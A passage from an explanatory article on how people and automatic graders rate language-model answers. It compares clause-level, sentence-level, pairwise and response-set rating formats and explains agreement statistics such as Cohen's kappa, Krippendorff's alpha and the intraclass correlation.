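Part of this gain comes from averaging many small verdicts, which cancels out random errors, so two raters can reach similar totals while disagreeing about particular clauses. The whole-summary ratings of the stories also came from an earlier study with different raters, which may have widened the gap. Even so, less noisy totals are useful for comparing systems.

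Judging summaries clause by clause takes a lot of work, so Krishna and colleagues also calculated the scores that a random half of the clauses would give. These scores ranked the summaries much as the full set did (Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings match, was 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between raters grew by 30–40%. Highlighting the relevant passages of the source did not help. Raters spotted planted errors 93% of the time without highlights and 92% with them, and most said they had to read the whole source anyway.

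The experiment covered only faithfulness, which a rater can check one statement at a time. It also gave every clause equal weight, so a dangerous error counted no more than a trivial one.

### Whole answers against sentences in medicine

In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the advantage extends to other criteria. They took 100 questions that patients had sent to K Health, an online clinic, and collected an answer to each from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, which made 300 question-answer pairs. Six physicians rated the pairs in two groups of three, so each pair had three raters.

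The physicians judged every answer on three criteria:

- **Correctness:** the answer fits current medical knowledge.
- **Relevance:** it addresses the question the patient asked.
- **Disclosure of risks:** it tells the patient about dangers and about reasons to avoid a treatment.

The raters judged the answers in both formats, in alternating blocks, with a detailed guideline for each format. In the sentence format, they judged up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer. The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which corrects for chance by treating every option as equally likely. For the sentence format, they calculated it twice, once on the verdicts for single sentences and once after combining these into a verdict on the answer.

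| Criterion | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Disclosure of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Rating individual sentences improved agreement on correctness, as LongEval would suggest, but agreement on relevance fell sharply. The correctness figures may somewhat overstate agreement, because nearly all the answers were correct and this kappa tends to be high when most ratings fall under one option.

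#### Why the criterion matters

Bologna and colleagues suggest that sentence rating suits criteria that involve checking one piece of text against known facts. For example, one patient asked whether the acne drug Accutane is like an antibiotic and whether it could harm a baby. GPT-4's answer mentions that the drug is a form of vitamin A. A physician can check that claim by itself, but needs the rest of the answer to judge its relevance, because the claim helps explain why the drug is not an antibiotic. One rater called the sentence format "kind of tricky" because the highlighted text still had to be read in context.

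Risk disclosure is harder to judge in either format because the rater has to work out what the answer should have said. Under the guideline, physicians had to judge whether the answer "details all potential consequences", but each could have a different list of consequences in mind. Agreement was only 0.24 even when raters saw the whole answer.

The researchers propose checklists of risks as a possible remedy but have not tested them. The checklists would serve the same purpose as a list of critical points for each question.

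#### Short answers and long answers

The format also changed which source of answers looked most accurate. Lengths in this table are in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process.

| Source of the answer | Average length | Correctness, whole answer | Correctness, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 106 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 124 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 170 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

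The physicians' answers came last when raters judged whole answers and first when they judged single sentences. Bologna and colleagues think that whole-answer raters mistook length and elaboration for correctness. This is plausible, because the guideline for correctness covered scientific evidence, appropriate certainty and contradictions, not extra detail. But nobody varied the length of an answer without changing its content, so something else about the physicians' style could explain the difference.

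Raters who judge one sentence at a time can miss cases where two sentences are each true but mislead together, such as when a correct dose follows the name of the wrong drug. The score of 0.99 may therefore be slightly too high.

On relevance, physicians scored below both models in both formats. This result is easier to defend because the relevance guideline asked for details and context. On disclosure of risks, the physicians' score rose from 0.03 when whole answers were rated to 0.29 when sentences were rated separately. The rule for combining sentence ratings may account for some of this rise, because an answer passed if even one sentence mentioned a risk.

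Earlier work also suggests that raters find it hard to keep criteria apart. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that factual errors and inconsistencies had little weight in raters' overall scores. Raters struggled to judge types of error separately, perhaps because their first impression of an answer influenced their other judgements. Showing raters one sentence at a time may weaken that impression.

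#### Time and sampling

Physicians took an average of 239 seconds to rate a whole answer and 460 seconds to rate its sentences individually. They found rating sentences harder and more mentally demanding but less frustrating, and they were equally confident in both kinds of rating.

To reduce rating time, Bologna and colleagues calculated scores from three sentences per answer instead of six. These scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the six-sentence scores, and they varied less between raters than whole-answer scores did on correctness and disclosure of risks. Rating six sentences took 460 seconds, so the researchers conclude that rating three would take about 230, roughly as long as rating a whole answer. The real saving could be smaller, because the rater still has to read the question and the full answer.

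The correlation is also less impressive than it looks. The three sentences are part of the six, so some correlation is guaranteed. If an answer's sentences had nothing in common, the expected correlation would still be

$$\sqrt{\frac{3}{6}} \approx 0.71$$

Sampling sentences works for estimating a system's average, since misses on some answers matter less over hundreds of items, but it is a poor way to find dangerous answers. If one of six sentences is false, a rater who sees three of them will miss it half the time. The rice answer has four sentences, so a rater who sees three would miss the toxin claim one time in four.

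#### How far the results reach

With only six raters, one unusual physician could shift the results noticeably. The researchers hired them through Upwork, a freelance platform, and could not fully verify their credentials. All the questions concerned primary care, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are now old models. Newer models may make fewer obvious errors, which would leave raters with more of the omissions and judgement calls on which these physicians agreed least.

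The physicians also rated six pairs twice, at the start and end of the study. On correctness, they gave the same rating both times in 97% of cases when rating whole answers and 86% when rating by sentence, although different physicians agreed with each other more when rating by sentence. Six pairs are too few to be conclusive, but rating by sentence may not make each rater more consistent.

### Choosing between two answers

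Raters often disagree because some are stricter than others. Suppose two raters both think an answer deserves 6 out of 10, but one passes anything above 5 and the other anything above 7. The first rater passes the answer and the second fails it. If they instead compare that answer with one they both think deserves 8, they both choose the better one, because comparing answers doesn't require a pass mark.

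Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the quality of answers A and B, and $t_k$ the threshold of rater k. The rater passes A if $q_A > t_k$ and prefers A to B if $q_A > q_B$. The preference doesn't depend on the rater's threshold, which is the main attraction of comparative judgement, a method that the psychologist Louis Thurstone described in 1927.

The argument assumes that raters see the same quality in each answer, but they often disagree about mixed answers. One rater may care most about the false toxin claim and another about the missing storage time. Raters may also interpret an ambiguous question differently. If the user gives no country, a British rater may prefer the answer "one day" and an American "four to six days". Comparison removes differences in strictness, but not in priorities or interpretation.

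#### How much comparison improves agreement

Comparing pairs improved agreement most clearly in a study of art. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by scoring each from 1 to 5 and by choosing between two at a time. Each expert worked on one of three types of painting. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.697 with scores and 0.795 with pairs. The gap tended to be larger on more subjective criteria, such as artistic conception.

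The experts made 45,900 comparisons but gave only 3,750 scores, although the researchers report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgements was equal. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, since n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 50 paintings of each type formed 1,225 pairs, and the experts judged about half of them.

Results from translation are closer to the task of judging model answers, and the gains there are smaller. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same professional translators judge the same texts in three formats. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, or simply chose the better of two. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure), was:

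| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| One translation, errors marked | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Two translations, errors marked | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Two translations, choice only | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Having raters choose between answers without marking errors barely raised agreement. Song and colleagues suggest that raters who only choose must weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once, while marking errors makes them look at specific faults.

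Raters marked errors much more consistently when they saw two translations side by side. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, raters marked the same words in both 68% of the time if they saw the translations together, but only 27% of the time if they saw them separately. A rater who judges answers one at a time can therefore penalise one system for a mistake she overlooks in another.

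The researchers estimated that simply choosing the better of two translations cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations. It also produced the most ties, 16% to 19% of segments compared with about 7% for single translations, so it was worse at separating systems of similar quality. However, some of the differences raters find when they score translations separately may be noise.

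#### When scores and choices disagree

Evaluators can't assume that rating single answers and choosing between pairs measure the same thing. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked people to rate single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, to choose between pairs of the same answers. The choice did not match the order of the ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons, including cases where only one format produced a tie.

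Ordinary disagreement between raters probably explains much of this. When the researchers compared one rater's choices with the majority choice of three others, the two matched only 63% of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie. The mismatched pairs also tended to be close in quality. But some of the difference looked systematic. In the cases the researchers examined, raters gave higher scores to answers packed with information, but preferred the more accurate answer when comparing two.

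The evaluation format also affected which system did better. Bansal and colleagues built one system using pairwise choices as feedback and another using ratings. When people chose between answers, the choice-based system beat the original model by 11.2 percentage points, and the ratings-based system beat it by 5.3. When people rated answers one at a time, the ratings-based system had the larger lead over the original, 5 points to 4.

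Comparing answers in pairs can also exaggerate small differences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) studied language models as judges and found that pairwise comparison magnified unimportant differences in tone and style. The comparisons could produce circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that no ranking fits all three choices. Human raters may be less prone to these faults, but evaluators should check for them before turning choices into a ranking.

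Asking raters to write a reason for each choice helps evaluators see why they made it. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), experts in seven fields chose between long answers and explained their choices. The paper recommends replacing a single overall score with separate judgements of aspects such as factuality and completeness. The same advice applies to a single overall choice between answers.

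### Professional work in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used pairs to judge much longer work. Its tasks came from 44 occupations and included drafting a legal document and preparing a sales forecast. For 220 of these tasks, experts compared models' work with a human professional's.

The graders worked in the same occupation that the task was drawn from. They saw the request, any reference files and the pieces of work without labels, though quirks of style could still reveal which model had produced a piece. They ranked the pieces by how well each met the request and explained their choices in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

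Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. At an hour per comparison, scoring one model takes nearly 2,000 hours of expert work.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues coded a preference for the model's work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's as 0. For two graders with scores $H_1$ and $H_2$, agreement on a piece of work is

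$$A = 1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

Matching verdicts score 1, opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie paired with a clear preference scores 0.5. On this scale, average agreement was 71% between experts and 66% between an automatic grader and the experts. These figures are not corrected for chance, and two people flipping coins, with no ties, would average 50%. The experts often disagreed about which piece of work was better, even with the full request and over an hour to spend.

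How evaluators count ties can also change a model's score. Suppose a model wins 40 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 40. Its score is 40% if only wins count, 50% if a tie counts as half a win, and 60% if ties count as wins, as in GDPval's headline figure.

In 2025, the best model on that measure was Claude Opus 4.1, at 47.6%. A 2026 conference poster for *GDPval* reported roughly 74% for the leading model, and developers have released stronger models since.

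### When the better answer is still not good enough

A model's win rate depends on the model it is compared with. Suppose one model tells users that cooked rice keeps for two weeks in the fridge and another says three. Every careful rater would choose the first answer, so the first model would have a perfect win rate even though its advice is dangerous.

More elaborate scoring methods have the same limit. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses blind comparisons on GDPval's tasks to give models Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. In the standard version, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

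$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A model rated 100 points above another is predicted to win about 64% of their comparisons. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave these predictions unchanged, so comparisons between models cannot determine which rating is acceptable.

Losses are just as hard to interpret. Patwardhan and colleagues took work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version and asked other experts how bad it was. In about 29% of their ratings, the experts judged the work unfit for use, including roughly 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In another 23%, they judged the model's work better than the human's. In the rest, almost half, they judged it acceptable but weaker. The original comparison had counted all of these equally as losses, though an employer would treat a usable report very differently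 from a dangerous one.

A second round of grading is a sensible addition to any pairwise evaluation where safety matters. After choosing the better answer, raters say whether each answer is fit for use. This second question reintroduces the problem of vague criteria, so the guideline has to define "fit for use".

Zhao and colleagues combined the formats differently, using paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on as anchors, or fixed points on the scale from 1 to 5. The pairwise choices then determined the order of the other paintings around these anchors. Two methods of converting the choices into scores gave results that differed by an average of 0.16 points with anchors and 0.28 without.

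Evaluators of model answers could adapt this by having experts agree on a barely acceptable answer and including it in the comparisons. For the Chicago user, it might read, "Refrigerate cooked rice within two hours and eat it within four days." An answer that regularly lost to this one would fall short of the standard, even if it often beat other models' answers.

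## Letting raters record more than one reasonable verdict

Most evaluations make raters choose one option, whether they are judging whole answers, sentences or pairs. Suppose a rater knows the official advice in both Britain and America, and must say whether "a few days, though it depends" is a correct answer to the rice question. The user has not named a country, so the rater finds Yes and No equally reasonable. If she picks Yes, her rating looks the same as that of an American rater who never considered another reading.

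The evaluator never learns that she also accepted No. Her rating also depends on what she does when undecided, which may have little to do with the answer. Some raters are lenient when in doubt, while others mark the answer down. A guideline can make everyone handle doubt the same way, as Ariel and Laban's rule for adjacent scores did, but the evaluator still can't tell from the scores how often raters needed the rule.

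### What each format records

Evaluators can give an undecided rater other ways to respond. For the rice answer, she might enter the following:

| Format | Her entry | What the evaluator learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Yes | The option she picked | Whether she also accepted No |
| "Maybe" option | Maybe | She did not settle on Yes or No | Why she did not |
| "Unsure" option | Unsure | She felt unable to judge | Which options she had ruled out |
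| Confidence rating | Yes, 55% sure | How firmly she holds her verdict | Whether the doubt lies in the question or in her own knowledge |
| Response set | Yes and No | Every option she finds reasonable | Which option she prefers |

Raters can mean different things by "maybe". One may mean that the answer is right in America but wrong in Britain, and another that half of it is false. A tie between two answers is also ambiguous, because a rater may call one when both answers are excellent or when both are dangerous. An evaluator who counts every tie as half a win treats these two cases alike.

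"Unsure" describes the rater more than the item. A rater who knows nothing about food safety should choose it, but one who knows both countries' limits should not, because she knows exactly what the verdict depends on. Evaluators must also decide how to count "unsure" ratings. If raters marked all 60 doubtful items in the earlier example "unsure", the system would score 80% (112/140) with those items left out and 56% (112/200) with them counted as failures.

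Users of some datasets can't separate uncertain ratings from definite ones. For their 2025 study of automatic graders, Guerdan and colleagues used Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people rated for toxicity, and had to treat "not toxic" and "hard to say" as one category. A comment that a rater was unsure about therefore counts the same as one she found harmless.

Confidence ratings mix two kinds of doubt. A rater who enters "Yes, 55% sure" may remember the official advice poorly, or she may remember it well and see that the question has two readings. In the second case, she could be certain that both verdicts are reasonable, but she can't record that on the form.

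A response set records every verdict a rater considers reasonable. In the 2025 study, the instructions for this format were "Select ALL options that could reasonably apply", while the forced-choice instructions were to select the one option that best applies. A rater can therefore select both Yes and No in a response set and still prefer Yes. An evaluator who also needs the rater's preference can ask for it separately.

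With two options, a response set is equivalent to a "maybe" button defined in the guideline as "both verdicts are reasonable". It is more informative on longer scales, where a rater can tick 3 and 4 but not 5. However, n options form $2^n - 1$ possible sets, or 31 on a five-point scale. Guerdan and colleagues had eight ratings per item for their summary-quality tasks, too few to estimate how often raters would use each of the 31 sets, so they reduced the scale to two categories.

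### How opinions become forced choices

In Guerdan and colleagues' model, a rater's forced choice starts from her stable response set, the options she would consistently accept if she worked carefully. For item i, the list $\theta_i^*$ gives the share of raters who hold each possible set. If the options are Yes and No, the list has three entries, for raters who accept only Yes, only No, or both.

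Before choosing, a rater may overlook a reasonable option or accept one she would reject on a careful reading. For each stable set, the error matrix $E_i$ gives the probability that a rater ends up with each possible response set. Multiplying $\theta_i^*$ by this matrix gives the distribution of observed response sets, the sets raters would report if the format allowed it.

The forced-choice matrix $F_i$ then gives the probability that a rater with each observed set picks each option. A rater who accepts only Yes picks Yes. A rater who accepts both may pick either, and the matrix records how often she picks each one. The distribution of recorded choices is

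$$O_i = F_i\,(E_i\,\theta_i^*)$$

The model rests on two assumptions:

- **Error rates are the same for all raters.** Once the item and the stable set are fixed, a mistake is equally likely whoever the rater is.
- **Undecided raters choose alike.** Once the item and the observed set are fixed, every rater has the same chance of picking Yes.

Both rates may differ from item to item. Guerdan and colleagues describe the assumption about errors as a simplification, and raters do vary in care and strictness. This variation matters less for a single group of raters, where the matrices can be read as group averages. It matters more if an evaluator estimates the rates from one group, such as medical students, and applies them to another, such as specialists.

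#### A majority that flips

Suppose 30% of raters accept only Yes, 30% accept only No and 40% accept both. Assume for now that nobody makes a mistake, so the error matrix changes nothing. If u is the chance that an undecided rater picks Yes, then

$$O_i = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & u \\ 0 & 1 & 1-u \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 \\ 0.3 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 + 0.4u \\ 0.7 - 0.4u \end{pmatrix}$$

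The top entry is the share of Yes ratings and the bottom entry the share of No ratings.

| How often undecided raters pick Yes | Yes | No | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine times in ten | 66% | 34% | Yes |
| Half the time | 50% | 50% | None |
| Once in ten | 34% | 66% | No |

The majority verdict flips even though no rater has changed their opinion of the answer. A single line in the guideline, such as "if in doubt, fail the answer", could cause this. With response sets, 70% of raters would include Yes and 70% would include No in all three rows.

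Response sets remove the effect of how people choose when undecided, but they don't correct mistakes. Suppose one in five of the undecided raters forgets the British advice and sees only Yes as reasonable. The observed sets are then 38% only Yes, 30% only No and 32% both, so support for No falls from 70% to 62%. The same mistake affects ratings that allow only one verdict. If undecided raters split evenly, the share of Yes ratings rises from 50% to 54%.

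Collecting more forced choices would measure the 66% more precisely, but it would not show how many raters accept both answers. The same figure would appear if 66% accepted only Yes, 34% accepted only No and nobody accepted both. Knowing that raters who accept both pick Yes nine times in ten would not settle the question, because a group with 48% accepting only Yes, 32% only No and 20% both would also produce 66% Yes. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, even without rater error, forced choices reveal the underlying response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that each rater finds exactly one option reasonable.

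#### Turning response sets into a verdict

Evaluators who collect response sets still need a rule for turning them into a score. In the notes to their code repository, *indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues count an item as having a property if the share of raters who include the relevant option exceeds a threshold, τ. In the example, 70% of raters include Yes, so the answer passes if τ is 50% but not if it is 80%.

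The right threshold depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If raters are judging whether food advice is unsafe, an evaluator might flag any answer that more than 20% of them consider possibly unsafe. For a trivia question, 50% may be reasonable. An evaluator who sets a threshold decides openly how much doubt is acceptable, whereas under forced choice this depends partly on raters' habits.

The evaluator can also report the doubtful items separately. The result for the system with 200 items could be "112 right, 28 wrong and 60 that raters could reasonably mark either way". That is more useful than a single percentage between 56% and 86%.

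### What this changes when evaluators choose an automatic grader

Guerdan and colleagues developed the model to study how developers choose automatic graders. Developers usually compare each grader's verdicts with those of people who had to pick a single verdict, and keep the grader that agrees most. This can favor a grader that handles doubt as people do, even if it judges the answers differently.

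The example below, adapted from their paper, shows how. The graders' figures are also percentages because a model can give different verdicts when it judges the same item repeatedly.

| | Accepts only Yes | Accepts only No | Accepts both | Picks when undecided | Yes under forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 40% | 50% | 10% | No | 40% |
| Grader A | 0% | 60% | 40% | Yes | 40% |
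| Grader B | 40% | 50% | 10% | Yes | 50% |

Grader A matches the human raters' forced choices exactly, but it rates No as reasonable every time, while only 60% of the human raters do. Grader B gives the same response sets as the human raters and looks worse on forced choices only because it picks Yes when undecided.

The researchers recommend comparing how often people and graders include each option, using the mean squared error. For two options, this is

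$$\text{MSE} = \frac{(h_{\text{Yes}} - g_{\text{Yes}})^2 + (h_{\text{No}} - g_{\text{No}})^2}{2}$$

Here h is the share of human raters who include an option, and g is the share of the grader's runs that include it. Among the human raters, 50% include Yes and 60% include No. Grader A includes Yes in 40% of its runs and No in all of them, so its error is 0.085, while Grader B's error is zero.

#### The experiments

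Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as graders on 11 existing rating tasks. One task covered toxicity, three covered whether one statement follows from another, five covered the quality or accuracy of summaries, and two covered chatbot replies. The models judged items in both formats. The researchers then checked how well each model's verdicts served practical purposes, such as deciding which items have a property and estimating how common it is.

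Models differed in how they chose among options that seemed reasonable, so they could not all have chosen the way the human raters did. Rankings by forced-choice agreement often differed from rankings by practical performance. In one comparison, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best grader but came fourth under the usual forced-choice method. Across the experiments, graders selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

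The size of the loss also depends on an assumption about the human raters. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to reconstruct the response sets. They repeated the analysis with different values of a parameter, β, the proportion of raters who picked the negative option but would also have accepted the positive one. They assumed that raters who picked the positive option would not have accepted the negative one. The experiments therefore show what would happen under assumed response sets, which may differ from those the raters would have given.

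The researchers also selected toxicity comments on which raters had agreed relatively little, so the effect would probably be weaker on a random sample. Even so, the worked examples show that the basic problem follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on these datasets.

Guerdan and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true response sets. Each simulation used 100 items and 50 artificial graders. Choosing graders by any of the agreement measures gave similarly good results when every item had one reasonable option, and also when people and graders leaned the same way on doubtful items. When people and graders leaned in opposite directions, agreement with the majority verdict became unreliable for choosing graders.

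In these simulations, one rating per item on fully specified tasks led to choices of grader as good as those from three ratings per item on tasks with doubtful items. An evaluator should therefore try to improve the guideline before collecting more ratings or changing the format. Guerdan and colleagues accept that added context and sharper definitions can reduce doubt, but argue that some usually remains for criteria such as helpfulness. Response sets are most useful for this remaining doubt, whether it comes from ambiguity or from vagueness, which Guerdan and colleagues distinguished in 2024.

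#### Using ratings that already exist

Evaluators who already have a large set of forced choices can keep them and add some paired ratings, in which a rater gives both her forced choice and her response set for the same item. According to the repository notes, about 100 paired ratings are enough for a reasonable reconstruction, though the researchers used 200, one per item, in their experiments on the existing rating tasks.

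Take the case above in which 34% of raters picked Yes and 66% picked No. If the paired ratings show that 55% of people who pick No would also accept Yes, the estimated support for Yes is

$$0.34 + 0.55 \times 0.66 \approx 0.70$$

This matches the true figure. The calculation works only if the 55% holds for that item. Guerdan and colleagues assumed one set of rates for all items. This assumption worked well in their experiments but could fail when items are doubtful for different reasons.

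If evaluators cannot collect paired ratings, they can try several plausible values of β and check whether the ranking changes. As a last resort, the researchers suggest Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the full distributions of human and model choices instead of only the majority verdicts. This measure still uses forced choices, so it cannot recover the options that raters left out.

### Effort and evasion

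Response sets may take more work, because a rater has to consider every option instead of stopping at the first good one. Guerdan and colleagues expect the effect to depend on the task. Ticking both Yes and No may be quicker than struggling to choose between them, but a rater may need longer when there are many options. They did not measure this and call for more research, so evaluators should time both formats in a pilot before a large run.

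Another worry is that raters will tick every option. The researchers reply that forcing a single choice only hides the uncertainty. This is a good answer for raters who find several options reasonable, but not for those who tick them all to finish sooner.

Raters who tick both options without reading the answer do more damage when the threshold is low. Suppose a quarter of the raters tick both "safe" and "unsafe" on every answer. A plainly safe answer still passes if the threshold for "unsafe" is 50%, but with a cautious threshold of 20%, every safe answer is flagged. Evaluators who use a low threshold therefore need to include some items with an obvious verdict and check who ticks both options on them.

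Guerdan and colleagues argue that hurried response sets can still identify the best automatic grader, because human errors affect every grader's comparison. Their simulations support this, but the graders' errors in those simulations were unrelated to the human ones. A real grader might make the same mistakes as hurried raters, for instance by preferring long answers, and would then look better than it is.

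Errors matter more when human ratings determine a system's score directly. In the simulations, even frequent errors had little effect on the estimated prevalence of a property if they favoured no particular option, but errors that favoured one option distorted the estimates much more. Ticking every box biases the score in this way when it depends on how many raters include "unsafe", because it can only increase that number.

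An "unsure" option makes evasion even easier, since a rater can choose it without naming any reasonable verdict, but it can also prevent guesses. The blog post *llm as judge both ways* (2025) describes a related test in which a language model chose which of two pieces of furniture better fitted a search query. When the model could answer "I don't know", its remaining verdicts matched human preferences more often, but it left many more pairs unlabelled.

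Being paid per item or fearing the loss of work may change how raters use an "unsure" option. The instructions for one of the 11 tasks in the 2025 study warned that low estimated accuracy could lead to disqualification. A rater given that warning might avoid "unsure" and guess what other raters would say. The same rater might choose "unsure" too often if there were no warning and each item paid a fixed amount.

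Evaluators can discourage both habits by asking for a reason. A rater who chooses "unsure" could select either "I lack the knowledge" or "the question lacks a fact I need", and in the second case name the fact. For the rice answer, she would write "country". The evaluator could send the item to a better-qualified rater if the rater lacks knowledge, or add the missing fact if the question lacks one. A rater who knows both countries' limits should tick both Yes and No instead of "unsure", and the guideline can include this case as a worked example.

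## Measuring how far raters agree

When several people judge the same answers, an evaluator can check how often their verdicts match. Researchers report this agreement with many different statistics. GDPval gives a plain percentage, CQA-Eval gives Randolph's kappa, and Song and colleagues' translation study gives Krippendorff's alpha. The same ratings can produce a high value on one statistic and a value near zero on another, so readers need to know how each one works.

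### Matches and chance

Percent agreement is the share of rater pairs that gave an item the same verdict. With K ratings per item, let $n_{ic}$ be the number of raters who chose option c for item i. Agreement on that item is

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_c n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1)}{K(K-1)}$$

If three raters mark the rice answer Yes, Yes and No, one of the three pairs matches, so $A_i$ is 1/3. The overall agreement, $p_o$, is the average of $A_i$ over all N items.

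People who pick options at random still match some of the time. Early studies of agreement made no allowance for this, according to *Beyond kappa* (1999), a review of agreement measures. Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to correct for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. The numerator is the raters' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement beyond chance they could have reached. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Values below 0 are possible, but only those between 0 and 1 have a useful meaning, according to *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes from the University of York.

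Three common versions of kappa differ only in how they estimate chance agreement. In the table, $p_{1c}$ and $p_{2c}$ are the shares of items to which raters 1 and 2 gave option c, $\bar{p}_c$ is option c's share of all ratings, and C is the number of options.

| Statistic | Chance agreement, $p_e$ | How a guessing rater would behave |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | $\sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$ | Picks each option as often as she does in the data |
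| Fleiss' kappa | $\sum_c \bar{p}_c^{\,2}$ | Picks each option as often as the whole group does |
| Randolph's kappa | $1/C$ | Picks every option equally often |

Cohen's kappa compares two raters and allows one to be stricter than the other. Joseph Fleiss's 1971 paper *Measuring Nominal Scale Agreement Among Many Raters* extended the idea to any fixed number of ratings per item, and different people can rate different items. Justus Randolph published another version in 2005 for studies in which nobody tells raters how many items to put under each option.

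With two options, Randolph's kappa is $2p_o - 1$, where $p_o$ is the observed proportion of agreement. Some papers call this PABAK. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of their labels, and the mean PABAK of 0.853 adds no information because it is calculated from that agreement.

All three versions require one verdict per rater. An evaluator who collected response sets can apply the versions to one option at a time, counting whether each rater included that option as the rater's verdict.

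### Near misses, numerical scores and missing ratings

On a scale from 1 to 4, the formulas above count a 3 against a 4 as a complete mismatch, just like a 1 against a 4. Cohen's weighted kappa, from 1968, makes large gaps count for more:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{c,d} w_{cd}\,o_{cd}}{\sum_{c,d} w_{cd}\,p_{1c}\,p_{2d}}$$

The term $o_{cd}$ is the share of items that rater 1 scored c and rater 2 scored d, and $w_{cd}$ is the weight for that disagreement. With quadratic weights, $w_{cd} = (c-d)^2$, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. Ariel and Laban used these weights for their lay raters.

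Klaus Krippendorff, a communication researcher, began developing alpha in 1970. It also compares observed with expected disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1}{m_i - 1}\sum_{j \neq k}\delta(x_{ij}, x_{ik}), \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b}\delta(x_a, x_b)$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is rater j's rating of item i, $m_i$ is the number of ratings that item has, and n is the total number of ratings on items with at least two. The function δ gives the size of a disagreement. For unordered options it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and for numerical scores it is the squared difference. $D_o$ compares ratings of the same item, while $D_e$ compares every rating with every other across all items. Because $m_i$ can vary, alpha still works when some raters skip some items.

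The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores. It measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between items. In its simplest form, the one-way version, it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (K-1)\,MS_W}$$

$MS_B$ is the mean square between items, which is large when items have very different average scores. $MS_W$ is the mean square within items, which is large when raters give the same item different scores. Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss set out six forms of the intraclass correlation in their 1979 paper *Intraclass Correlations: Uses in Assessing Rater Reliability*. The forms differ in whether the same raters judge every item, whether those raters represent a larger group, and whether the final score comes from one rater or an average. *Large sample variance of kappa in the case of different sets of raters* (Fleiss, Nee and Landis, 1979) shows that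 kappa and the one-way form become identical as the number of items grows.

Different agreement statistics can give very different results for the same ratings. Suppose one rater gives five answers 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and a stricter one gives them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Percent agreement is 0% and Cohen's kappa is −0.19. Weighted kappa with quadratic weights and alpha with squared differences are both 0.80, and the one-way intraclass correlation is 0.82. A form of the intraclass correlation that ignores constant differences in strictness gives a perfect 1. That 1 is useful if the evaluator only wants to rank the answers, but misleading if answers need a 6 to pass, because the raters disagree on whether the first answer passes.

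| Statistic | Ratings per item | Scale | Missing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two or more | Unordered options | Can use whatever pairs exist |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Unordered options | Needs both ratings |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Ordered options | Needs both ratings |
| Fleiss' and Randolph's kappa | Two or more | Unordered options | Usual formulas need K ratings on every item |
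| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Any, with a suitable δ | Allowed |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more | Numerical scores | Usual formulas need K ratings on every item |

### How 90% agreement can give a kappa below zero

Suppose two raters judge 100 answers. Both accept 90 of them, and each rater alone rejects 5 of the others.

| | Rater 2 accepts | Rater 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1 accepts** | 90 | 5 |
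| **Rater 1 rejects** | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 90% of the answers. Each accepts 95% overall, so two people who accepted answers at random at that rate would agree on

$$p_e = 0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$$

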